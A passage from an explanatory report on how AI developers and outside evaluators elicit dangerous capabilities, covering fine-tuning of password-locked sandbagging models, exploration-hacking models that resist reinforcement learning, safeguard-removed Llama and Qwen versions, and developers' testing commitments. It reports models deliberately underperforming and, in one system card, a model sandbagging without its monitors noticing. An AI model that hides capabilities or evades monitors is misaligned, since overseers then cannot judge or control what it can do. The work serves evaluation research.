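Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) found almost the opposite pattern in *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*. When they fine-tuned two password-locked versions of the open-weight model Mistral, accuracy reached only 28% and 18%, whereas putting five worked examples in the prompt gave 58% and 51%. On a circuit-broken version of the first model, however, fine-tuning reached 58%.

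The data probably explains some of this. Niyigaba and colleagues took their demonstrations from MMLU, the general knowledge test, but Hofstätter and colleagues had used WMDP to lock the Mistral models. That resembles training Oak on the wrong task. Niyigaba and colleagues also used few examples, such as four or sixteen in one comparison, while the 2024 study had needed hundreds for multiple choice.

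Results also varied widely between runs. Niyigaba and colleagues told the open-weight Qwen3-32B to underperform, then fine-tuned it in five separate runs. It averaged 77% on a science exam, with a spread of ±32 points. If an evaluator trains a model only once, on a few examples from a related subject, and sees no gain, they have learned very little about what the model can do.

### How to tell revealing from teaching

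The amount of data is often the best clue. *Bits That Count*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, found that revealing an ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a single example is sometimes enough. It uses a measure that Donoway and colleagues define, excess description length (EDL). For each training example, the evaluator records how badly the model predicts the answer just before training on it, and subtracts how badly the finished model predicts answers to new questions:

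EDL = Σᵢ [loss on example i before training on it − average loss of the finished model on new questions]

The loss is −log₂ of the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, so EDL is in bits. Suppose two models start by guessing on a four-option test, a loss of 2 bits per question, and finish at 0.5 bits. The first reaches 0.5 bits after one example, so its EDL is 1.5 bits. The second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, with an average excess loss of 0.75 bits per example, so its EDL is about 750 bits. The two models' scores before and after training may be identical, but the second took in 500 times as much information.

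The number of weights that have to change may also help show whether fine-tuning reveals an ability or teaches a new one. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can close up to half the performance gap between an untuned model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters can close 95% of the gap, and a change that small leaves little room for new knowledge.

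There are exceptions in both directions. The locked models needed hundreds of multiple-choice examples to show an ability they certainly had, while a fast gain may only mean that the model has learned the test's answer format. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for learning the subject.

A model can also improve quickly because its training data leaks the test answers. One task in the auditing game was tic-tac-toe against a program that always responded in the same way, so a single demonstration of a win gave the model a list of moves that would win every time. Most models' scores rose to nearly 100%. An evaluator who considered only the amount of training data would mistake this for a hidden ability. Evaluators should search the training set for test questions and close variants of them, and ideally write some new questions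 after they have finalized the training set.

Testing the model on subjects the training didn't cover is also useful. If training on chemistry problems improves its answers in biology, the examples can't have supplied those answers directly. The small gains from OpenAI's extra biology training for gpt-oss fail this check because they didn't carry over to SecureBio's tests.

A lack of carry-over between tasks doesn't show that an ability is new. Oak was hiding its hacking ability, and training it on other tasks didn't bring that ability out. Carry-over doesn't show that a model was hiding anything, either. The honest Llama 3.1 8B gained as much on reasoning tasks from a coding example as from an example of those tasks.

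A weaker model can serve as a control. In the invented example from earlier, a university group's training raised a model's score on hacking challenges from 30% to 50%. Suppose the same training raises the score of an older model, known to be poor at hacking, from 10% to 29%. Most of the newer model's gain then probably comes from the training data or from learning how the test works, not from anything special in that model. If the older model only reaches 12%, the newer one had something the older one lacked.

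That something could be a hidden ability, but it could also be a greater capacity to learn, since stronger models often get more out of the same examples. The group could distinguish between these by checking how quickly the newer model improved. Reaching 50% after three examples would suggest that it already had most of the skill, while improving slowly over thousands would suggest that it was learning the skill.

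Some gains fit neither description. A model may have the skills for every step of an attack but be unable to complete it because it stops too early, and training may teach it to keep going. In such a case, the important questions for the developer's test are how much training was needed and who could have done it.

### Why real hidden abilities may be harder to find

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that researchers told or trained to underperform. These may be easier to unlock than a model that hides an ability without being told or trained to. A password lock can be a simple switch, and experimenters often train the hidden skill heavily before they lock it, so the skill may be easier to bring out than it would be in an ordinary model.

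Greenblatt and colleagues found that small models locked from the start of training took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked later. *An empirical study of methods for sfting opaque reasoning*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports difficulty training models to sandbag in a way that withstands even weak retraining. If a lock is that fragile, opening it is weak evidence that the same method would work on a model that actively resists it.

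A model with its own reasons to hide something might also adapt. It could do well on any task that looked like training but still fail elsewhere, and the evaluator would see a successful result. But it might be easier to catch than Cedar, whose behaviour was built in, because a model that has to work out when and how to fail may do so in its written reasoning, where someone can read it.

The auditing game also used a small sample of ten models, counting a practice round, and one blue team. Both sandbaggers in the main game came from the same original model. Taylor and colleagues therefore give no estimate of how often their methods would work. They tested only tasks with clear right answers.

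Fine-tuning worked best with correct demonstrations, but evaluators of dangerous capabilities often lack them. For a long research task, there may be nobody who can write one, especially if the model is better at the task than the available experts. The evaluator then has to use reinforcement learning, which can only reward good answers that the model produces. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that withheld such answers and so resisted reinforcement learning on biosecurity and AI research tasks. Supervised training on worked examples quickly restored the abilities, but evaluators who have no such examples can't use this method.

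## When outsiders get a higher score, what does it show about the developer's tests?

When outsiders get a higher score than the developer, the developer may have tested carelessly, but the outsiders may also have removed the model's refusals, given it more attempts, or trained it on data that nobody had before its release. The outside studies since 2025 differ a lot in what they changed, and some are weaker evidence against a developer than they appear from their headline figures.

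### Llama and Qwen without their safeguards

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI (2025) compared open-weight models with versions whose refusals they had removed, either by further training or by editing the weights. They call the difference in dangerous ability between the two versions the safety gap.

The most direct test would put real weapons questions to a model and compare its answers with an expert's. Dombrowski and colleagues know of no such test and think that publishing one could be a security risk, so they multiply two figures that are safer to collect:

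effective dangerous capability = accuracy on related harmless questions × share of harmful requests the model complies with

For biology, the first figure comes from the multiple-choice questions in WMDP. The researchers count whichever letter the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so a model gets a score even if it would have refused to answer. The second figure comes from 283 open-ended questions about biological weapons. An AI judge decides whether the model helped, but it has no reference answers to check the help against.

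They tested five Llama 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters. Accuracy rose with size, from about 55% to about 85%, and removing the safeguards hardly changed it. But the original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests, while modified versions complied with up to 95%.

At 95% compliance, the smallest model would have an effective dangerous capability of 0.55 × 0.95 = 0.52, and the largest would have 0.81. Most of the original models stayed below 0.05 whatever their size, so the gap widened with model size. Llama 3.3 70B was the exception, because it complied more often even with its safeguards on. The Qwen 2.5 models showed the same pattern.

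FAR.AI's result is a strong argument against judging an open-weight model by how often it refuses, but it doesn't show that a developer's knowledge test missed anything. If Meta had given its ordinary Llama models the same multiple-choice questions and scored them the same way, it would have got about the same accuracy as FAR.AI got from the modified ones. The gap widens with model size because larger models know more, and a tester could see that without removing any safeguards.

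The product is also a rough measure. A model that guessed every answer and complied with every request would still get 0.25. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that they may overestimate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at harmless ones. Some of the modified versions also did worse on harmless trivia questions, by 10 to 30 percentage points on an AI judge's ratings, which the multiple-choice scores didn't reveal. On the other hand, *A Toolkit for Estimating the Safety-Gap* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, says that the datasets are small and may not fully reveal what a model can do.

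### A terrorism pilot that mostly measured willingness

In a 2026 pilot, Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, put harmful requests to 27 models and graded nearly 2,500 responses. Two of them were open-weight models that third parties had modified to remove refusals and put online. These two complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

Those two figures measure willingness to comply, so a model that agreed to everything and got every answer wrong would also reach 100%. They are also weak evidence of what the original developers missed, since a developer already knows that a model without refusals will comply.

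The pilot also examined the quality of responses. Graders compared them with what a competent person could find by searching the web, and checked the accuracy of answers about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. Fifteen of the 27 models gave at least one answer about these weapons that went beyond public information. This is closer to a test of ability, but it covers only the requests that a model answered, so a model that knew a great deal and always refused would look harmless.

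The results are probably too low for the ordinary models, even as a measure of willingness. Each prompt was tried only once, with no follow-up after a refusal. Changing the stated purpose from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%, although the technical content of the request stayed the same.

### What $36 of computing added

The best-known outside result in cybersecurity is about ability. In *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025), Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, most of them at Princeton, studied how much an attacker could improve a hacking agent with little money and no help from experts or stronger models. They used an open-weight Qwen2.5 coding model with 32 billion parameters and limited themselves to 8 hours of computing on an Nvidia H100 chip, which cost less than $36.

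They tried five kinds of improvement:

- giving the agent more attempts at each challenge;
- letting each attempt run for more steps;
- having the model rewrite its instructions after each failure;
- training the model on its own successful solutions;
- having the model redesign the software that runs it.

The main test had 36 capture-the-flag challenges from a competition for high-school students. Within the budget, the best method raised the success rate from 58% to above 81%, a relative increase of more than 40%. Wei and colleagues argue that risk assessments should account for such improvements.

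It would be easy to read this as a result about fine-tuning, but the counts of unsolved challenges in the appendix point elsewhere.

| Version of the agent | Average number unsolved, out of 36 | Share solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original, one attempt | 16.2 | 55% |
| Trained on its own solutions, one attempt | 16.8 | 53% |
| With redesigned software, one attempt | 13.2 | 63% |
| Original, ten attempts | 7.0 | 81% |
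| Original, ten attempts with rewritten instructions | 6.7 | 81% |

(The study's estimates of the single-attempt score vary slightly, which is why the table starts at 55% and the headline gain starts at 58%.)

Repeated attempts account for nearly all of the improvement. Rewriting the instructions helped more after five attempts than after ten, when the model solved only about a third of a challenge more on average. Wei and colleagues report that training the model on its own solutions consistently improved its performance, but the appendix counts show slightly more failures afterwards. The training set contained only 33 successful solutions to a separate set of practice challenges, and the training method used 7.1 of the 8 hours.

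How much an outsider's higher score counts against a developer depends on how the developer already tests its models. Wei and colleagues report that OpenAI allowed 12 attempts when it tested o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic allowed 30 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer that reported the success rate after 12 attempts would already have captured most of the $36 gain, which a developer reporting a single attempt would have missed.

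An attacker may get only one chance against a live system. For that case, Wei and colleagues compare single-attempt scores, where the gains within the budget were much smaller.

The challenges were easy, too. On two harder sets, the same agent solved about 3 of 40 challenges in one and 6 or 7 of 200 in the other, with one attempt at each challenge. Letting it run for 30 steps instead of 20 made almost no difference. The study's margins of error cover variation between runs on the same challenges, so they don't measure how well the result would carry over to other challenges.

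Larger fine-tuning efforts have had clearer results. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) reports that a seven-person team fine-tuned three open-weight models and raised their success rates by an average of 23.76% on CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, and 10.49% on a pool of capture-the-flag tests. A year earlier, OpenAI had gained almost nothing from training gpt-oss on a few hundred challenges. Fine-tuning efforts differ greatly in size and effect, so a developer that tried a small one hasn't ruled out that a larger one would produce gains.

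### Seven explanations for a gap

At least seven things can make an outside score higher than the developer's, and several often occur together, so people need to know what caused a gap before they blame the developer for it.

| Explanation | How it raises the outside score | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | The outsiders' version answers questions that the developer's version declined | Compare the two versions on the questions that both attempted |
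| Tools | The outsiders gave the model a browser, a terminal or better agent software | Run the developer's version with the same tools |
| Number of attempts | The outsiders counted a success in any of several tries | Compare scores for the same number of attempts |
| Model version | The outsiders tested a later snapshot or an updated model | Match the exact versions and dates |
| Leaked questions | The model, or its new training data, contained the answers | Use private or newly written questions |
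| Chance | The test was small, or the outsiders reported only their best run | Repeat the runs and use more questions |
| Further training | The outsiders revealed an ability or taught a new one | Look at how much data it took, and train a weaker model as a control |

The number of attempts can make a bigger difference than all the others, and it is the easiest to correct for. If a model solved a challenge in c of n runs, evaluators estimate the chance of at least one success in k attempts as

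1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose a model solves a challenge in 3 of 12 runs. Its score for one attempt is 25%. For four attempts it is 1 − 126/495, or about 75%. Two groups could publish these two figures from exactly the same runs, and a reader who didn't notice the number of attempts would see a 50-point gap. If the developer publishes the number of successes for each challenge, outsiders can convert its results to match their own.

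Tools are harder to match because two setups described as using "the same tools" can differ in many small ways. Shao, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Effective Offensive Security LLM Agents*, studied how hacking agents' performance depends on settings such as how randomly the model picks its words and how long its output may be. An outside group that spends a month adjusting such settings may build a better agent than the developer's without changing the model.

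Developers often keep training a model after they send it out for testing. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model can change so much in the last 20 working days before release that the version evaluators tested is too different from the one the public gets. A gap between a pre-release score and a later outside score may therefore come from the developer's final weeks of training.

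Leaked test questions are a particular risk after fine-tuning, since the outsiders choose the new training data. The best protection is to keep some questions private. SecureBio has a set of tasks that it doesn't share, so it can check whether a model scores equally well on questions that can't have been in its training data.

### A worked example

Suppose an outside group tests a model on a set of cybersecurity tasks and improves its score in three steps.

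| Version | Score | Points added |
|---|---|---|
| As released | 25% | |
| Without refusals | 45% | 20 |
| Without refusals, with better tools | 55% | 10 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 65% | 10 |

The group could truthfully announce that the model's real score was 40 points higher than the public version's. But if the developer had tested a helpful-only version before release and reported 45%, it would already have found the 20 points lost to refusals. Of the 20 points still in dispute, 10 come from tools and 10 from fine-tuning, so the dispute about fine-tuning concerns a quarter of the 40-point gap.

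The size of each share depends partly on the order of the steps. If the released model would do as well on the tasks it refuses as on the ones it attempts, a drop from 45% to 25% means that it refuses about 44% of the tasks. Better tools raise its accuracy on the tasks it attempts from 45% to 55%, so adding them to the released version would raise its score only from 25% to about 31%. Tools would then seem to add 6 points and removing refusals 24, though the total would still be 30. A group that wants to say how much each change mattered should test the combinations separately, or at least report the order it used.

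Chance could also explain the last step, the gain from 55% to 65% after fine-tuning. With 40 tasks, the standard error of that difference is about 11 points, so a 10-point gain would not be unusual even if the training had done nothing. With 400 tasks, the standard error falls to 3.4 points and chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Training the model several times also helps, because one lucky run can make an unreliable method look reliable.

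If the 10-point difference remains after these checks, the group still has to find out whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. Even a new ability could worry the developer if the developer had published the weights.

### When a gap counts against the developer

A developer is at fault for not using a method only if somebody knew of the method before the release and the developer could have afforded it. Giving the model more attempts and rewriting its instructions easily meet both conditions, since they cost a few dollars and need no special skill. A training set that an outside team assembles a year later does not, although the general idea of collecting a large one was already known. The developer also had a much larger budget than most outsiders, so it can't easily dismiss a method as too expensive if a university group can afford it.

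American law may support the same conclusion. Wei and colleagues note that courts may consider modifications that a developer could have foreseen when deciding liability for harm. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed, explicitly covered versions of a model fine-tuned with less than a set amount of computing power.

The developer's own framework also matters, because it records what the company said it would measure. If a company has written that it tests open models with fine-tuning, but reports a score obtained without fine-tuning, it has broken its own rule, whatever the outsiders find. If the framework requires measuring only the public system's performance, the outsiders' higher score is a reason to criticize the framework, since the staff who ran the test may have done exactly what it required.

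Then there is the decision that depended on the score. In the worked example, the developer reported 45%. What the outside results mean depends on where it had set its capability threshold:

- If the threshold was 50%, better tools alone would have put the model over it. The developer missed the threshold for want of a fairly ordinary improvement, and that is the most damaging case.
- If the threshold was 60%, only fine-tuning takes the model over it. The gap counts heavily if users can train the model and much less if nobody outside the company can.
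- If the threshold was 70%, the model stayed below it in every version. The decision was still correct on the evidence, but the margin has shrunk from 25 points to 5, so a further small improvement could change it.

The size of the gap therefore doesn't show by itself how serious it is. A model whose score rises from 5% to 30% may still be far from dangerous, while one whose score rises from 58% to 61% may have needed safeguards that the developer never added.

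Neither FAR.AI nor the Princeton group showed that a developer's test had scored a model too low, because neither had a developer's score to compare with its own. According to Dombrowski and colleagues, Meta generally doesn't publish figures for the dangerous capabilities of its Llama models, and Alibaba's report on Qwen 2.5 had only a brief safety evaluation, which covered subjects such as fraud and privacy. The companies can instead be criticized for publishing no adequate test, which may be worse than publishing a flawed one.

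### When outsiders find no gap

A higher outside score on the same test of the same model proves that the developer's score was too low as a measure of the worst case, unless chance or leaked questions explain the difference. An equal or lower outside score doesn't prove that the developer's score was high enough, because both scores are only lower bounds on what the model can do.

In the worked example, outsiders with access only to the public version could add their own tools and reach 31%, below the 45% the developer had reported. They might conclude that the developer had been thorough and even generous, although the same model was capable of 65%. They would have missed the gap because they could not remove the refusals or train the model.

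Independent evaluators have known about this for some time. *UK AISI early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists the need for a helpful-only version of a model alongside the ordinary one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) identifies the depth of outsiders' access as a central difficulty and adds that only a few well-resourced organisations can run rigorous tests.

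Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access, so that developers and evaluators can at least say clearly what an evaluator had.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Questions and answers only, but with a helpful-only version, snapshots from training, the model's written reasoning, and the option to switch filters off | System prompt, topics in the training data, brief statements about internal tests, and details of the safeguards |
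| AL2 | All of that, plus fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data and the probabilities behind each word | A detailed description of how the developer ran its tests |
| AL3 | All of that, plus the model's internal activity and full control over the training method | Full internal test reports and a detailed breakdown of the training data |

An evaluator at AL1 could remove refusals, the first step of the worked example, and could probably add better tools, the second. The third step, fine-tuning, requires AL2. So even if an AL1 evaluation finds no gap, fine-tuning might still have raised the score. Charnock and colleagues think that leading developers could offer AL2 today without a significant security risk, for example by letting evaluators train the model through an interface that keeps the weights on the company's servers. They also admit that evaluators could leak or misuse what they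 learn, such as weaknesses in the safeguards.

Lack of time limits outsiders as much as lack of access does. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research, an evaluator, and UK AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, a team can run tests it already has, but it probably can't build new agent software or investigate and rerun failed tests, let alone collect a training set.

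Evaluators have tried to set their own minimum standard. In December 2025, Stosz, Elmgren and colleagues published AEF-1 for the AI Evaluator Forum, which Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum* describes as a network of independent evaluation organisations. According to Charnock and colleagues, the standard calls for "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". It also recommends that evaluators see the system prompt, earlier internal test results and other relevant information.

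AEF-1 recommends that evaluators have access to fine-tuning when users can fine-tune the model. This matches the test to what real users could do, but it also means that an evaluator can meet the standard on a closed model without fine-tuning it. If someone later stole that model's weights, or the developer opened a fine-tuning service, the evaluator's result would not cover the new situation. Users can already fine-tune an open-weight model, so an evaluation of one without fine-tuning would not meet the recommendation.

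Evaluators may also get less access than they were promised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that evaluators work inside the developer's systems and agree on their rights before the review begins. Otherwise, the company could restrict them halfway through, perhaps when they want to follow up a worrying result. The proposal also warns that the assessment could be less credible if the developer has too much control over the evaluators' notes and records.

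Some outside tests are designed to check a developer's results rather than to find a gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or claims. Repeating the developer's test can expose errors in how it was run or scored. But if both groups use the same weak prompts and basic tools, they will get the same low score, and their agreement shows only that the test is repeatable.

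Readers often can't tell which kind of test they are looking at. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applies AEF-1 to real evaluation projects, judged the evaluators' access and independence from outward signs because the contracts were confidential. It also cautions that something missing from a report may still have happened. METR once received no scores from OpenAI to compare with its own, only an assurance that its findings did not contradict the company's internal results.

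ISED Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to explain what risks they were testing for and in what contexts their results apply. When outside evaluators find no gap between their score and the developer's, the most useful addition would be a list of what they could not try. "We matched the developer's score in five days, with refusals on and no fine-tuning" is a modest finding, but it is more useful to a reader than "We found no evidence of hidden capabilities", which could describe the same work without mentioning its limits.

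## What have developers promised, and what do their reports show?

Among the leading developers, only OpenAI has promised to test versions of its models trained for particular dangerous tasks, and it later narrowed that promise. Most of the big American companies now report testing versions that don't refuse harmful requests. Task-specific fine-tuning is still rare, and the gpt-oss study is the main published example.

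If a developer's report doesn't mention task-specific fine-tuning, the developer may have promised the test and skipped it, which breaks a commitment. It may never have promised the test, in which case critics should object to its policy. Or it may have run the test and kept the result private. Outsiders often can't tell whether an unreported test was run.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In its first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, OpenAI said it wanted to measure the worst known case in each area of risk. It would test ordinary models with carefully written prompts, as well as versions without safeguards that had been fine-tuned for the particular kind of misuse. OpenAI labelled the framework a beta version and called it "a living document".

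In *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models*, Steven Adler compared this promise with OpenAI's published reports in early 2025. Adler called the plan "truly laudable and great" and wrote that no other company had committed to anything as strong. But the reports didn't make clear that OpenAI was carrying out the plan. Adler thought every leading company should run such tests, and that those unable or unwilling could still make smaller improvements.

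In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time for safety testing and had kept its fine-tuning commitment only in a limited way. It said OpenAI had fine-tuned an older, less capable model and had never reported how newer ones such as o1 and o3-mini would score after similar training. People familiar with these tests said they were expensive because they needed outside experts, special datasets, engineers and computing power. OpenAI replied that there was no agreed recipe for fine-tuning, that its methods were the best it could manage, and that its reports described them openly.

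OpenAI had a point about the recipe, since results in the experiments on hidden abilities varied so much with the examples and the method. But there was no agreed recipe when OpenAI made the promise in 2023 either, and four months after the article, OpenAI published its own recipe for gpt-oss. OpenAI also didn't say in its reply that it had fine-tuned the newer models and kept the results private. The most likely explanation is that it didn't run the promised test on those models.

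### How the promise narrowed

OpenAI issued a new framework that same month. In it, OpenAI commits to testing a version with "a negligible rate of safety-based refusals", making a separate variant if necessary, and to using the model's highest settings and the best scaffolding available. Its commitment to fine-tuning is weaker, since fine-tuning appears only as an example of matching the test to the access that attackers are likely to have. OpenAI's earlier promise to fine-tune was general, but the new one depends on how it releases the model. Adler soon pointed out on X that OpenAI had left this out of its list of changes.

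OpenAI may also have to reassess an existing model if it lets customers fine-tune it or releases the weights. But a footnote says that models the company itself fine-tunes from one below the High threshold will ordinarily need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to expect a significant gain in capability. This default is sensible for a model tuned to write customer emails but would be a poor guide for one trained to find software flaws, since such training aims at a significant gain.

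The framework also gives a possible reason to fine-tune closed models. If a model might be sandbagging, OpenAI's listed response is to find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or else to assume a cautious upper bound on what the model can do. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had pushed the model to evade them, and it found Astra better aligned overall than its predecessor. Even so, training was needed to expose a sandbagging model in the auditing game, so a developer that takes the risk of sandbagging seriously may need to fine-tune its model even if customers can't.

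OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. Where it explains how it analyses and accepts risk, OpenAI promises state-of-the-art evaluations and safety margins, but doesn't mention model versions without refusals or with further training. It also says it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it couldn't rule this out. This caution can partly make up for weak elicitation if the company recognises that its tests were weak. The older framework still matters because OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach when announcing the new one.

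OpenAI is now revising the older framework too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that this is because models are approaching or reaching the company's critical thresholds. The plans in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cover monitoring, alignment and security, but not changes to how the company elicits dangerous capabilities. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still followed the areas and thresholds of the framework's 2025 version.

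*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observes that the 2025 framework doesn't discuss the details of the capability evaluations. To learn how thoroughly OpenAI tested a model, readers have to look at what the company published about that model.

### What OpenAI reported for recent models

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared these reports in its *AI Safety Index* (2026). According to the index, OpenAI gave outside researchers versions of GPT-5.5 with reduced refusals for both biology and cybersecurity tests, and switched off the content filter for the biology tests. OpenAI also allowed repeated attempts and provided tools. The institute found no mention of task-specific fine-tuning.

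That omission matters less when OpenAI had already decided that a model was over a threshold, because a higher score after fine-tuning wouldn't change the decision. The clearest case is GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI judged in September to have reached Critical in cybersecurity, the highest threshold in the framework. Fine-tuning couldn't move the model into a higher category, though it could still show how strong the safeguards need to be.

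With GPT-5.5, OpenAI also drew conclusions that depended on low scores. It treated the model as High in biology but below Critical, partly because the model stayed under preset scores on tests of autonomous laboratory work and biological design. It also judged the model to have no plausible chance of reaching High in AI self-improvement. Those are the places where a missing fine-tuning test could hide a mistake. (It would take a large gain to overturn the second judgement, since OpenAI found only modest improvement over the previous model.)

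OpenAI's descriptions of its tests aren't always consistent. Both frameworks say that a single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on capabilities. But in an August 2026 update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI wrote that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". Maximum effort is a good choice for such a test, but the result is still a lower bound.

### Anthropic

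In the October 2024 version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to test models without safety mechanisms such as harmlessness training, on the assumption that attackers might jailbreak a model or steal its weights. It also promised basic fine-tuning to make the model follow instructions, use tools and refuse less often. Beyond that, it promised only to "consider" how much a realistic attacker might gain. Anthropic has since moved to version 3.0, so its current promises may differ.

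Anthropic's reports match its promise about refusals fairly well. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic used helpful-only versions of Claude Opus 4.7, along with extended reasoning and specialist biology tools, in tests covering chemical and biological weapons and AI research. It did something similar with Mythos 5.1 later in the year, using an earlier snapshot.

The cybersecurity tests of Opus 4.7 are harder to interpret. Anthropic ran them at the default effort setting with extended thinking off, although it gave the model a separate tool for reasoning between steps. The institute lists no helpful-only version for these tests. Anthropic also said it had experimented during training with ways to reduce cyber capabilities specifically, and it judged the result roughly similar to Opus 4.6.

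If that training worked, nobody can tell from an ordinary test whether it removed the abilities or only made the model less likely to show them. The experiments with password-locked models suggest that a little fine-tuning can bring back a suppressed ability, so there is especially good reason to test a model like this with task-specific fine-tuning. The institute found no report of such a test. The practical danger is limited for now because outsiders can't train Opus 4.7 without stealing its weights or getting access from Anthropic.

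Anthropic had not promised to do task-specific fine-tuning, so leaving it out didn't break a commitment. The company also acted cautiously when it found it hard to be confident about whether Opus 4.7 could help people make known weapons, deciding that the model needed strong safeguards anyway.

### Google DeepMind

In the 2025 versions of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind promised to equip models with suitable scaffolding and "other augmentations", so that its tests would cover the systems people were likely to build with the models. Fine-tuning could count as an augmentation, but the wording doesn't commit the company to it. It also doesn't clearly require the company to test a version that doesn't refuse requests.

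The Future of Life Institute lists, for the testing of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an extended reasoning mode, tools and multi-turn conversations, but not a helpful-only version or fine-tuning. Google DeepMind gives outside evaluators access with safety filters switched off, but this doesn't remove any refusals trained into the model.

Google DeepMind decided that Gemini 3.1 Pro was below its first threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The model gave accurate and actionable information, but its instructions for the critical stages weren't complete and detailed enough. Either a lack of knowledge or training to withhold operational detail would produce this result, so safety training could have affected the company's conclusion. Some of the test questions also varied how harmful the user's intentions were, which could well have triggered refusals.

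There is no evidence that refusals lowered the result. Google DeepMind also used multiple-choice questions, which refusals are less likely to affect, and relied on experts to interpret the results as a whole. But testing a helpful-only version would have been a simple way to check whether refusals mattered, and several competitors now report having one.

The lack of a fine-tuning test is also harder to defend for Google than for Anthropic, because Google's cloud customers can fine-tune some Gemini models. Google limits how they can do this, and the model they tune may not be the one that Google DeepMind tested most thoroughly. Still, the company's reports should cover fine-tuning because real users have access to it.

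### Meta and xAI

Meta has improved the most on this point. In 2025, the institute found no mention in Meta's reports of a version without refusals. For Muse Spark, Meta tested a helpful-only version on chemical and biological risks and on social engineering. It also measured how often the model refused during cybersecurity tests, which gives readers some way to judge whether refusals lowered the scores.

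Meta acknowledged that it ran some sensitive evaluations on an isolated computer cluster without external tools, and it described the results as a lower-bound estimate. It concluded that, without safeguards, Muse Spark met its "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological threats. Because the model had already met the threshold, better elicitation could not have moved it across, as with Astra in cybersecurity.

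xAI also reported testing versions of Grok 4.1 without safeguards, and did so across several areas of risk. But it didn't assign the model a risk level, and the institute found no procedure connecting a crossed threshold to a decision about release. A good test has little effect if nothing follows from the result. xAI could fine-tune Grok, get a much higher score and still have no rule telling it what to do.

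### The makers of open models

Fine-tuning tests matter most for open-weight models, but the companies best known for these models report the least about such tests. The Future of Life Institute found no description of elicitation for dangerous capability evaluations in the reports on DeepSeek V4, Z.ai's GLM-5, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 Max or Mistral Large 3. DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had not published a safety framework, and the institute urged Mistral to publish a full one.

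Some of these companies do run tests that would help assess risk. Z.ai, for instance, reported that GLM-5 scored 43.2% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find vulnerabilities in real open-source software. Z.ai presented the score as a sign of the model's quality, without saying what level would be dangerous or how much fine-tuning might raise it. The company also told the institute that it had commissioned no outside safety testing before release.

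These companies never promised to fine-tune their models when testing for dangerous capabilities, so they haven't broken a promise. They may have run such tests privately, but outsiders have no more reason to assume that they did than that they didn't.

The institute stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, so the index can't show whether Mistral ran such tests on Large 4, its open-weight model from October. The index also doesn't cover Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, or Amazon, which released Ergo in December. The British and American institutes that assessed Kimi K3 reported no tests of further training, but Moonshot may have run its own.

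### What changed between 2025 and 2026

In a 2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute asked about helpful-only models and task-specific fine-tuning separately. The table shows that comparison alongside the 2026 index, and what the evidence suggests about fine-tuning.

| Company | Versions without refusals, 2025 | Versions without refusals, 2026 | Task-specific fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
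| OpenAI | Tested | GPT-5.5: reported for biology and cybersecurity | Promised in 2023 and apparently not done for newer models; promise narrowed in 2025; done and published for gpt-oss |
| Anthropic | Tested | Opus 4.7: reported for weapons and AI research | Promised only to consider the possible gain; none reported |
| Google DeepMind | None mentioned | Gemini 3.1 Pro: none listed | No specific promise; none reported |
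| Meta | None mentioned | Muse Spark: reported for weapons and social engineering | None reported |
| xAI | No tests reported | Grok 4.1: reported across several risks | None reported |
| DeepSeek and Z.ai | No tests reported | None mentioned | No published framework; none reported |
| Alibaba | Not compared | None mentioned | No published framework; none reported |
| Mistral | Not compared | None mentioned | None reported |

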